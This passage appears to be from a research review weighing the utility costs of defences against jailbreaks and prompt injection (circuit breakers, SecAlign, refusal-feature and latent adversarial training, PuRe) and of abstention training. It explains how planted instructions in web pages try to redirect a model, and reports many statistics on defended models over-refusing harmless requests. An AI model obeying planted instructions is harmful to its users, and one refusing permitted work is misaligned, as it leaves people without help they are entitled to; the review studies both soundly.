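Here h represents a harmful request, r is the part of h that lies along the refusal feature, and h′ represents a harmless request. The last term preserves ordinary behaviour, using 5,000 harmless UltraChat examples. Yu and colleagues also added 150 examples from XSTest.

Prompt injection calls for a different response. If a web page contains a planted instruction, a good model ignores it and carries on with the user's task, so it has no reason to refuse. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore train on inputs that contain a planted instruction, each with two possible responses. One, y₊, does the user's task, and the other, y₋, obeys the planted instruction. The loss is

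−log σ( β log [π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)] ),

where π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more likely, and y₋ less likely, than under the original model.

SecAlign's training measures both changes against the original model, which limits how far the model drifts, and adjusts less than 0.5% of the weights. But its dataset has no clean inputs, because every example contains a planted instruction. The other three defences also train on ordinary conversations.

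### Scores on knowledge and conversation

MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. MT-Bench has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and another language model marks the replies out of ten. The table gives scores before and after each defence. Sheshadri and colleagues used only the first question of each MT-Bench pair and scored replies from 0 to 1, so the table shows their scores multiplied by ten.

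| Defence and tester | Model | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (Zou) | Mistral-7B | 59.1 → 58.9 | 7.60 → 7.53 |
| Circuit breakers (Zou) | Llama 3 8B | 65.6 → 65.0 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Latent adversarial training (Sheshadri) | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 → 61.3 | 8.39 → 8.29 |
| Latent adversarial training (Yu) | Llama 3 8B | 65.9 → 63.8 | 7.24 → 6.54 |
| Refusal-feature training (Yu) | Llama 3 8B | 65.9 → 65.2 | 7.24 → 6.98 |
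| Refusal-feature training (Yu) | Mistral-7B | 58.9 → 58.2 | 7.02 → 6.94 |
| Refusal-feature training (Yu) | Gemma-7B | 52.0 → 52.4 | 6.60 → 6.53 |

Latent adversarial training causes the clearest loss of knowledge. It lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by more than two points in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, and again in tests by Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues found a much larger drop in conversational performance than Sheshadri and colleagues did. Both groups tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so differences in training are unlikely to explain the gap. The defence may harm follow-up replies more than first replies, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test follow-up replies.

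Some of these losses may come from the extra fine-tuning rather than the adversarial part. Yu and colleagues checked this by training the same models on the same data without removing the refusal feature. On all three models, this plain refusal training gave MMLU and MT-Bench scores no better than those of the full defence, so removing the feature caused no measurable loss of its own. But in the equivalent comparison for latent adversarial training, Llama 3 8B scored 63.9 on MMLU after plain refusal training and 61.3 after training that perturbed both its embeddings and its deeper layers, so the perturbations seem to have caused that loss.

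Chen and colleagues tested the SecAlign defence on AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4-turbo compares a model's replies to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The undefended Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B chat models had win rates above 70%, and SecAlign did not lower either rate. An earlier defence, StruQ, which trains the model towards the right response but not away from the wrong one, lowered Llama 3 8B's win rate by about 4.5 points. With either defence, three other models scored within 0.7 points of their undefended versions, and the test's standard error is about the same size.

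Of these teams, only Zou and colleagues included a truthfulness test among their main benchmarks. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

| TruthfulQA score | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| With circuit breakers | 67.0 | 51.7 |
| R2D2 | 45.5 | – |
| Cygnet | – | 60.0 |

Circuit breakers made almost no difference. R2D2, a Mistral model trained against automatically generated jailbreaks, scored 21 points lower than the original chat model, but two points higher on MMLU. Zou and colleagues note that R2D2 had received only supervised fine-tuning, so the gap may reflect the rest of its training rather than the defence. Its MT-Bench score was also lower in their comparison, at 6.00 against 7.60. But when Yu and colleagues applied the R2D2 method to Mistral-7B, the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.02 to 6.97.

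Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. It scored eight points higher than the original model on TruthfulQA and matched or beat it on the other five benchmarks. Since circuit breakers alone did not change the TruthfulQA score, the gain presumably comes from the other methods or from the combination.

### Why knowledge scores can miss a loss of usefulness

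A multiple-choice test usually takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so it counts every question as answered, even those the model would have refused in conversation. If a defended model refused a random 10% of harmless requests and handled the rest as well as before, the share it answered correctly in conversation would fall by a tenth, but its MMLU score, scored this way, would not change.

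A test can also miss an increase in refusals because of its subject matter. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With Self-Reminder or RPO, two defences that add text to the prompt, the average refusal rate on science, mathematics and programming questions stayed below 1%. The models could have declined these questions but rarely did, presumably because little in them looks dangerous. But on harmless XSTest prompts, the refusal rate rose from 12.2% to about 20.6% with Self-Reminder and 28.3% with RPO.

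XSTest exposes the problem because its prompts contain alarming words or topics. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that this contrast tests whether a system responds to a person's intent or only to keywords. A defence that refuses everything containing the word "kill" would do well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the safe ones.

### How often do defended models refuse harmless requests?

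Zou and colleagues measured refusals on 500 non-toxic English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, taken from the WildChat collection. Circuit breakers raised refusals from 10 to 17 for Mistral-7B and from 11 to 31 for Llama 3 8B. The increase for Mistral-7B could easily be chance, but refusals nearly tripled for Llama 3 8B. Because a model with circuit breakers may produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal, which a search for refusal phrases would miss, the researchers also looked for improbable text.

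Circuit breakers raised the share of requests the model refused from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues defend the higher rate by pointing out that R2D2 refused 10.6% and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused 20.6%. Those comparisons help someone choosing between models, but they don't measure the effect of circuit breakers.

XSTest is a poor test of the released circuit-breaker models because their training data included it. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared them with versions trained without XSTest. Without it, the Llama model complied with slightly fewer XSTest prompts, but the Mistral model's compliance dropped drastically because it had learned to output gibberish as a defence. Training on ordinary UltraChat conversations was evidently not enough to keep Mistral answering harmless requests that sound risky.

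Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by training on 150 XSTest prompts. They tested on 100 others, and the table shows the share of those 100 that each model complied with, averaged over three automated judges.

| XSTest compliance (%) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.2 | 92.4 | 89.2 |
| Plain refusal training | 96.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Refusal-feature training | 97.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
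| R2D2 | 90.2 | 80.0 | – |

With only 100 prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about three points, so most of these differences are too small to interpret, though R2D2's 12-point drop on Mistral-7B is large enough. The results for refusal-feature training are probably close to its best case, since the model was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports much higher over-refusal rates in another comparison. It proposes a defence, similar to that of Yu and colleagues, that removes the refusal direction at random during training. Its over-refusal test counted both direct and indirect refusals.

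| Over-refusal (%) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| Random removal of refusal direction | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |

The comparison has no undefended models, so it cannot show how much any defence increased over-refusal. It does suggest that adversarial methods need not cause more over-refusal than plain refusal training, which had a higher over-refusal rate than circuit breakers on all four models. No defence had the lowest rate on every model, because random removal of the refusal direction had the lowest of the three on Mistral-7B and the highest on Gemma-7B.

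The choice of test can affect the measured refusal rate more than the choice of defence. In the same comparison, Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training refused 28.5% of harmless requests. Yu and colleagues found that it failed to comply with 2% of their XSTest prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 0.2% on harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones, counting only replies that contained standard refusal phrases. Readers therefore need to know the test, the counting rule and the undefended model's rate on the same requests to interpret a refusal rate.

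This difficulty remains with newer tests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) suggests that XSTest may have become too easy for the best models. *ORFuzz* (2025), which used human judgements to identify flaws in existing over-refusal benchmarks, provides a harder set of 1,855 prompts. Ten models refused 63.6% of them on average. The prompts came from an automated search for ones that trigger over-refusal, so this figure does not estimate how often people meet unnecessary refusals in everyday use. The set is better suited to comparing a model before and after a defence is added.

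### When a user's instruction looks like an attack

A model trained against prompt injection has to distinguish the user's instructions from planted ones. In SecAlign's training examples, the planted instruction always follows the data for the real task. On those examples, the simpler rule "ignore whatever comes last" would work just as well as recognising who gave an instruction.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuned defences rely on a task's position in the prompt and on individual words. When a prompt contained two harmless tasks, the defended models often refused the second more than half the time, and in some cases up to 90% of the time, although they handled the same tasks correctly on their own. Inserting one word that is common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while matched control words did not.

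In the same experiments, accuracy fell sharply on MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). Defended models therefore often keep their scores on knowledge tests, but not always. The test format may partly explain the drops. *Heads of Security* (2026) found that SecAlign did much worse than an undefended model in several few-shot settings, where the prompt includes worked examples before the question. A model that has learned to ignore later instructions could mistake the question for part of an example.

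Conversations caused similar problems. *Heads of Security* tested SecAlign on 100 three-turn conversations, with a new user instruction in each turn. The model sometimes kept answering an earlier instruction, treated a new one as data for the old one, or combined the two. AlpacaEval2 could not have revealed these errors, because each of its 805 instructions stands alone. *Heads of Security* suggests that they occur because SecAlign's training data contain only single-turn examples. This is plausible but untested, and the paper also presents a rival defence, which changes only how the model directs its attention.

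A more controlled experiment separates the effect of the loss from that of the data. *RAISED* (2026) trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 examples with three objectives, then measured how far the model's output probabilities had drifted on 500 ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning and the type of preference loss that SecAlign uses caused measurable drift. Self-distillation, which trains the model towards its own responses, largely avoided it. This fits the result for latent adversarial training, where a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions generally worked better than fine-tuning on UltraChat. *RAISED* does not claim that the drift makes answers worse, since probabilities can change without making a reply less accurate.

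*RAISED* identifies a second drawback for models that use tools such as search engines. Sometimes a tool's output contains instructions the model needs. For example, a user may ask for help installing a program, and the model has to follow the steps on the program's website. A model that ignores every instruction outside the user's message may fail to finish such a task.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested a successor to SecAlign, from the same developers, on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction-following and tasks with tools. The largest drop for the 70-billion-parameter version was 2.7 points. This is much broader evidence than AlpacaEval2 alone, but it does not rule out the failures in longer conversations.

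Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) trains a few artificial embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all, and places them before the input. The reported loss of utility is minimal, and a developer who doesn't need the defence can omit the embeddings to recover the original model exactly.

### Reasoning about attacks before answering

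Adversarial scenario extrapolation involves no training. Rashid, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Can Handle It*, prompt the model in three steps:

1. Imagine three ways in which the user's query could be part of an attack and lead to an inappropriate response.
2. Devise a strategy against each of them.
3. Answer the original query in the light of this analysis.

The table shows results without and with the method. "Outright rejections" are refusals of a single sentence with no explanation.

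| Model | TruthfulQA correct (%) | MMLU correct (%) | Outright rejections of jailbreak prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 → 92.5 | 78.2 → 82.0 | 88.3 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 → 88.3 | 85.0 → 86.6 | 23.2 → 18.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.0 → 88.6 | 77.5 → 78.8 | 13.5 → 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.7 → 99.1 | 71.7 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 3.95 |

The abstract reports outright rejection rates below 4%, but of these four models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rate that low. Mistral-7B, tested separately, had no outright rejections. More importantly, the rates were measured on 20,000 jailbreak prompts, not harmless requests. The method is designed to replace blunt refusals with explained ones, which count as safe responses. The figure therefore covers only refusals without an explanation, and is no evidence that over-refusal is rare.

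The TruthfulQA scores come from 437 questions likely to prompt the model to repeat a misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory. Suspicion helps a lot on such questions, but it may help less with a question about when a bridge opened, which depends on whether the model knows the date. A cautious model can also score well without knowing the facts, because "There is no evidence for that" is often a correct reply to a question about a myth. Outright refusals do not explain the gain, since Rashid and colleagues saw none on this test.

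All four models improved by 1.4 to 5 points on MMLU, which is a better guide to ordinary questions. Rashid and colleagues attribute this to the multi-step reasoning, which directs more attention to the task. If they are right, the gains may not require the adversarial scenarios. A fair test would have the undefended model do the same amount of ordinary reasoning before it answers, but in the main comparison it answers directly.

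### Which costs have researchers measured well?

Tests of multiple-choice knowledge and the general quality of short replies rule out a large loss in standard formats for most of these defences. Researchers often measure refusals too, but their tests differ so much that the rates are hard to compare across papers. Evidence on few-shot prompts, longer conversations and tasks with tools is recent and covers only a few defences.

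The largest gap in the evidence is on factual errors in free text. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval2 use free text, but the judge gives an overall verdict, so a fluent reply with one wrong date can still do well. Rashid and colleagues also tested summaries of news articles using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. Replacing the right name with a wrong one would barely change that score. None of these measures counts the false statements a model makes before and after a defence.

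Counting false statements is not enough to measure hallucination if the defence also changes how often the model refuses. Over-refusal on XSTest depends on whether a request sounds dangerous, which has no obvious connection with whether the model knows the answer. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 harmless questions right and 40 wrong, and a defence makes it refuse 10 of them regardless of whether it knows the answer. On average, it would then give 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which is four fewer false statements but also six fewer correct answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answers would still be 60%.

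## Does removing dominant directions leave better features?

Removing the dominant direction from a model's internal representations probably does not leave better features, at least in the small classifiers on which researchers have tested it. Although the removal makes these models much harder to fool, it usually makes them slightly less accurate on clean inputs.

Abouzaid and colleagues attribute part of their defence's clean accuracy to useful features, which come from a component that removes dominant directions. The idea is that the remaining features, called structural features, carry more information about a text's meaning. The best-specified method of this kind is PuRe, which Wang and colleagues designed for classifiers. These classifiers, like those in the earlier experiments, cannot abstain.

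### How PuRe works

BERT-base turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector of 768 numbers, which it revises layer by layer. PuRe works on the vectors from the final layer:

1. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, X.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes X as a sum of simple patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest first. Here v₁ is the dominant direction, u₁ gives each token's relative position along it, and σ₁ is the size of the whole pattern.
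3. Subtract the first pattern: X′ = X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ. The product Xv₁ measures how far each token vector extends along v₁, so each token loses exactly that part of its vector.
4. Apply a form of self-attention that has no trainable weights, which combines information from across the text.
5. Average the resulting vectors into one and pass it to a small classifier, which chooses the label.

PuRe then fine-tunes the whole model as usual on unaltered text with the removal in place, so fine-tuning can move useful information out of the direction that PuRe deletes. PuRe also finds a new v₁ for each text, whereas older methods remove the same directions from all texts.

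### A small example

Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). Their squared components sum to 27 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so v₁ is the first axis. PuRe subtracts (3, 0) from each vector, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). This removes the part the tokens share and keeps the differences between them.

Whether this helps depends on what the shared part represented. If the 3 only reflected the presence of common words, the classifier loses nothing. But suppose a positive review has these three vectors and a negative one has (−3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 0). After the removal, both reviews have identical vectors, so no classifier could tell them apart. This could happen in practice because a label such as "positive" applies to the whole text, so every token's final vector may encode it.

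The three remaining vectors in the example average to (0, 0), so plain averaging would erase their differences as well. Attention can preserve part of these differences if it gives some tokens more weight than others.

Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector, which would turn the tokens into (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Their dominant direction would then be the second axis, and removing it would leave nothing. PuRe's formula does not subtract the average, so its dominant direction is the one with the largest magnitude rather than the largest spread, and it will often lie close to the average token vector.

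### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table shows results for BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning and with PuRe. The attack, TextFooler, replaces the words that most affect the classifier's prediction with similar ones.

| Dataset | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 92.09 → 90.88 | 6.32 → 30.37 |
| MR | Film reviews | 85.64 → 85.64 | 5.35 → 25.89 |
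| CR | Customer reviews | 92.28 → 88.82 | 3.99 → 37.23 |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective | 97.40 → 96.75 | 25.30 → 67.85 |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | 84.40 → 82.20 | 2.32 → 17.22 |
| SICK | Entailment | 86.93 → 84.32 | 20.81 → 38.67 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 61.51 → 59.57 | 3.68 → 11.62 |
| CSQA | Common sense | 57.17 → 55.96 | 3.28 → 7.61 |

Clean accuracy fell on seven of the eight datasets and stayed the same on MR. The average loss was about 1.7 points. Some of the individual losses are uncertain, since the table gives one score per setting and CR's 3.5-point drop amounts to only 13 of its 376 test reviews. But the direction is very consistent. Wang and colleagues also tried PuRe on 13 models with SST-2, and clean accuracy fell for all of them, by 0.5 points (RoBERTa-large) to 6 points (the smallest version of OPT, a generative model).

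According to Wang and colleagues, very common words tend to line up with the dominant direction, so most of what PuRe deletes is not useful for classification. They acknowledge that a small part is useful, and that the loss could be greater on other tasks. In legal documents, for example, the dominant direction might represent a key legal concept.

Wang and colleagues tested whether removing more of the dominant directions improves the remaining features in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, using SST-2.

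| Directions removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.47 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 91.43 | 9.06 |
| 3 | 91.16 | 13.18 |
| 5 | 87.64 | 13.73 |

Clean accuracy fell each time the researchers removed more directions. Removing the fourth and fifth lowered it by a total of 3.5 points and added almost no robustness. In BERT, clean accuracy dropped sharply once they removed more than one direction.

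PuRe mostly made classifiers worse at labelling texts from a source they had not trained on, whereas more meaningful features should have helped. A BERT model trained on customer reviews scored 84.24% on SST-2 film reviews with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.65% with PuRe. PuRe also lowered clean accuracy from 85.37% to 82.18% when the model was trained on SST-2 and tested on customer reviews, and by 0.2 points when it was trained on SST-2 and tested on MR.

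Accuracy rose only when the model was trained on MR and tested on SST-2, from 93.68% to 95.72%. But SST-2 draws its sentences from the same collection as MR, so this model had probably trained on some of the test sentences. Even the ordinary version scored higher on SST-2 after training on MR than after training on SST-2 itself.

### Which part of PuRe does the work?

PuRe both removes a direction and changes the attention. Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately on SST-2 and MRPC. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler.

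| Version | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.09 / 6.32 | 84.40 / 2.32 |
| Removal only | 91.71 / 10.27 | 84.12 / 7.83 |
| Attention only | 91.98 / 16.09 | 83.48 / 12.35 |
| Both | 90.88 / 30.37 | 82.20 / 17.22 |

Removing dominant directions lowered clean accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.4 points without the new attention and by 1.1 to 1.3 points with it. Removal alone also gave less robustness than the new attention alone. On SST-2, combining the two raised accuracy under attack by 24 points, compared with 14 points for the sum of their separate effects. On MRPC, the combined gain was about equal to the sum.

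A third factor is randomness. To save time, PuRe estimates the dominant direction with randomised SVD, which works from a few random combinations of the data. Exact SVD did much worse on MRPC, even though it removes precisely the direction that causes the problem according to the theory. Clean accuracy was 75.77% with exact SVD and 82.20% with the randomised version, and accuracy under attack was 3.86% and 17.22% respectively. The exact version was hardly more robust than ordinary BERT and almost nine points less accurate on clean text.

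Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness acts as a mild regulariser and makes the model's output harder for an attacker to predict. TextFooler chooses its edits by repeatedly querying the model, so noisy outputs could make those choices worse. If so, part of PuRe's robustness has little to do with the quality of its features.

For SST-2, the paper gives two clean scores for the randomised version, 90.88% and 91.76%. The reported attack success rates are consistent with the lower score. The loss of clean accuracy on SST-2 may be avoidable, because PuRe scored 92.15% on clean text and 27.84% under attack when the estimate used 16 random vectors instead of 8. At that setting, it classified only one more of the 1,821 clean sentences correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did. That was also the best clean score among seven settings, so it is better evidence that a model can gain robustness with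 little loss of clean accuracy than that its features improved.

### The dispute over isotropy

Wang and colleagues expected the removal to help because it should make the vectors more isotropic, or more evenly spread in all directions. They reasoned that this leaves fewer weak spots for an attacker to exploit. Researchers were already debating whether isotropy also makes vectors more useful on ordinary text.

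The case for isotropy began with static word vectors, which represent a word the same way wherever it appears. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that these vectors share a large component and that much of the rest lies in a few directions. They subtracted the average vector of the vocabulary and then removed the top two or three directions, which largely reflected word frequency. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity rose by 2.3% on average, and sentence-similarity scores rose by 4%. Text classifiers built on the new vectors improved in 34 of 40 cases, by 2.85% on average.

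Removing dominant directions can improve results on similarity tests because these tests compare vectors by their cosine, and a large shared component can hide the differences between vectors. In the worked example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 because the shared 3 outweighs the difference. After the removal, their cosine is −1. The problem can be severe in real models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an average cosine of about 0.99 between BERT's vectors for different texts, so cosine barely distinguishes them.

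A trained classifier benefits less from this removal because it can learn to ignore a useless direction. Let P be the operation that removes a fixed direction from a vector x. A linear classifier with weights w applied to the reduced vector computes w·(Px), which equals (Pw)·x, so a linear classifier with weights Pw gives the same answers from the original vector. Removing a fixed direction therefore cannot enable a linear classifier to do anything new, although it may make good weights easier to learn. PuRe removes a different direction from each text, so a gain is still possible in principle.

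Other researchers found useful information in the directions that Mu and Viswanath discarded. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) tested translation into English from Azerbaijani, Belarusian and Galician. Removing the top directions from the word vectors lowered scores for all three languages, apparently because it destroyed information about syntax. Kaneko and Bollegala (2020) likewise found in *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* that keeping the top directions was useful.

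Similar evidence exists for vectors that depend on context, like BERT's. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that the dominant directions among punctuation marks and very common words carry information about the sentence's structure and syntax. Removing these directions may therefore delete some grammatical structure, which makes the name "structural features" a little misleading.

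Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) showed in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* that fine-tuning can reverse the effect of removing dominant directions. They subtracted the average vector, removed the 12 most dominant directions and measured how well the models' similarity scores for sentence pairs matched human ratings.

| Correlation with human ratings (× 100) | Before removal | After removal |
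|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 54.14 | 69.20 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 84.41 | 82.14 |
| RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 33.99 | 65.99 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.08 | 79.71 |

When Rajaee and Pilehvar instead removed the 700 least dominant of fine-tuned BERT's 768 directions, it still scored 82.93, so removing 12 dominant directions did more damage than removing 700 minor ones. They conclude that fine-tuning concentrates information about the task in the dominant directions. They removed the directions after fine-tuning, whereas PuRe removes one during it, so the model can adapt. This may be why PuRe's losses are usually small.

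Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, changed isotropy during fine-tuning, which makes their experiment a closer comparison. They minimised

ordinary loss + λ × (1 − IsoScore*),

where IsoScore* is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if one direction contains all the variation. A positive λ encourages isotropy and a negative one discourages it. Across three BERT-like models and nine tasks, discouraging isotropy raised the average score in 21 of 27 cases, while encouraging it lowered performance on nearly all tasks.

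Many of the gains are too small to trust individually. BERT's score on SST-2, for example, rose from 92.40 to 92.65, which is less than the ordinary model's standard deviation of 0.41 across random seeds. Some gains are clearer, such as BERT's rise from 87.02 to 87.76 on SQuAD, but at least one score clearly fell. DistilBERT dropped from 87.40 to 86.25 on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question. Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned extra settings for their own method, which gave it a slight advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

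They have a plausible explanation for the trend. A good classifier keeps the classes apart, say with positive reviews near 3 on some axis and negative ones near −3. The vectors then vary a lot along that axis, and an isotropic space would need equally large variation along every other axis. They also cite other researchers' mathematical argument that isotropy and clustering are incompatible goals.

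In some models, a single coordinate is enough to separate the classes. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models and then tried to classify texts using only the highest-variance coordinate and a simple threshold. On SST-2, GPT-2 scored 91.77% with its full vector and 91.69% with that one coordinate, while BERT dropped from 91.86% to 77.58%. A dominant direction can therefore hold nearly everything a classifier needs, but conclusions about one model may not apply to another. The direction that dominates across texts is also not necessarily the one that PuRe would remove from each text.

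Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure isotropy. Many use the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff reject this measure because it is near 0 whenever the average vector is zero, even if all the vectors lie along one line. Wang and colleagues report that an estimate of anisotropy (lack of isotropy) fell from 0.129 to 0.008 with PuRe, but such estimates are usually average cosines, so the fall might only mean that the average vector moved closer to zero.

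More recent evidence suggests that the best level of isotropy depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that more isotropy has improved similarity scores and document retrieval but does not necessarily improve clustering. It suggests that recent embedding models adjust their isotropy to suit the task. That would reconcile most of the results above, since removing dominant directions helps when comparing unadapted vectors by cosine similarity but tends not to help a model fine-tuned for classification.

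### How to test for better features

The attention-only version is a fair control for PuRe because it has the same attention, pooling, classifier and fine-tuning but skips the removal. It had higher clean accuracy than PuRe on both SST-2 and MRPC. On the other six datasets, Wang and colleagues compare PuRe only with models that lack both the removal and the new attention.

Another useful control is to remove a random direction instead of the dominant one. If this produces the same gain, the gain cannot come from removing the dominant direction in particular. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) used similar reasoning when it restricted fine-tuning to a small set of directions. A few weights changed abnormally much when the directions suited the task, but not when they were random, so the restriction alone did not cause the large changes.

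Removing a random direction is a weak control on its own because, in 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for only 0.13% of the squared length on average, compared with 93% for the dominant direction in the worked example. Removing the second-largest direction, or the dominant direction of some other text, might be a better control. Because PuRe's results depend so much on randomised SVD, every version should also use the same amount of randomness.

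Probes can test more directly what information remains after the removal. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. *Lost in State Space* uses probes because fine-tuning could add information and obscure what the vectors already contained. For PuRe, one could train separate probes on the original vectors, the remainder and the deleted part. If the structural-features explanation is right, probes on the remainder should do at least as well on new texts as probes on the original vectors, and probes on the deleted part should do little better than chance. Separate probes for meaning, syntax and word frequency would show what kind of information the removal deletes.

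Wang and colleagues do not report using probes or removing random directions. Their largest models have about 500 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as the Llama 3 8B model that Abouzaid and colleagues used. They do not test free text and leave open whether PuRe would suit models that write. They warn that the deleted directions may carry subtle details, and that losing these would make the writing more generic.

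## What does a model gain and lose by learning to abstain?

A model that learns to abstain makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers. In several experiments from 2026, models lost roughly one correct answer for every one or two errors they avoided, and some stopped answering almost entirely.

Abstention is the second of two reasons Abouzaid and colleagues give for their defence's clean accuracy. Researchers have tried to produce abstention by blocking answers that look uncertain, fine-tuning models to say they are unsure, and rewarding models for declining to answer.

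### Blocking uncertain answers

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, H is 0.33 nats. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39 nats.

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model refuse to answer whenever the entropy of its first output token exceeds a threshold. They wanted to stop attacks that make a model state a chosen falsehood, such as "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller". One attack replaced a few tokens in an ordinary question, and another used a string of meaningless tokens. With a threshold of 1.6, the defence let through all the original questions and blocked 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the meaningless prompts.

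We can learn little from this experiment about hallucination on clean inputs, because Yao and colleagues built their dataset from questions that the models had answered correctly, which left no clean errors for the threshold to catch. The test also seems to have been small, possibly as few as 26 questions, since the reported attack success and refusal rates are all multiples of 1/26.

The entropy of the first token is also a crude guide to whether a model can recall a fact. A correct answer could begin with "Steve", "Apple" or "The", which raises the entropy even if the model would give the same name each time. Conversely, a model may almost always begin with "The founder of Apple is" and then spread its probability over many names.

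### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, trained models to report their own uncertainty:

1. Ask the original model every training question and compare its answers with the correct ones.
2. Add "I am sure" to the examples it got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong. Keep the correct answer in both cases.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples.
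4. When a new question comes in, let the model answer and then ask whether it is sure. Combine the probability of its answer with the probability of its stated certainty to get a certainty score.

Users can discard answers with low certainty scores. To test these scores, Zhang and colleagues ranked answers from most to least certain and calculated average precision, which is higher when correct answers rank above wrong ones. For example, two correct answers followed by a wrong one give an average precision of 100%, while a wrong answer followed by two correct ones gives 58%.

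R-Tuning had a higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain, from 51.9% to 68.9%, was for LLaMA-13B on MMLU topics that also appeared in its training data. On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-Tuning declined to answer 87–99% of the questions, compared with 1–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that always claimed to be unsure would score 100% on these sets, so this result is less impressive than it looks.

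These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from early 2023 and newer experiments show more clearly how many correct answers a model can lose through R-Tuning.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

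p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, so the model should answer only if

p > (1 + r) / 2.

Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and r for abstaining. To maximise its expected score when r = 0, it should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When r = 0.3, it should answer only if its chance of being right is more than 65%. Many training schemes instead give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. *TIAR* (2026) criticises these schemes for encouraging models to guess.

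Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will lose correct answers. Suppose it declines ten questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right. On average, it avoids four errors and loses six correct answers. With r = 0.3, declining is still better, because it earns 3 points and answering earns 6 − 4 = 2.

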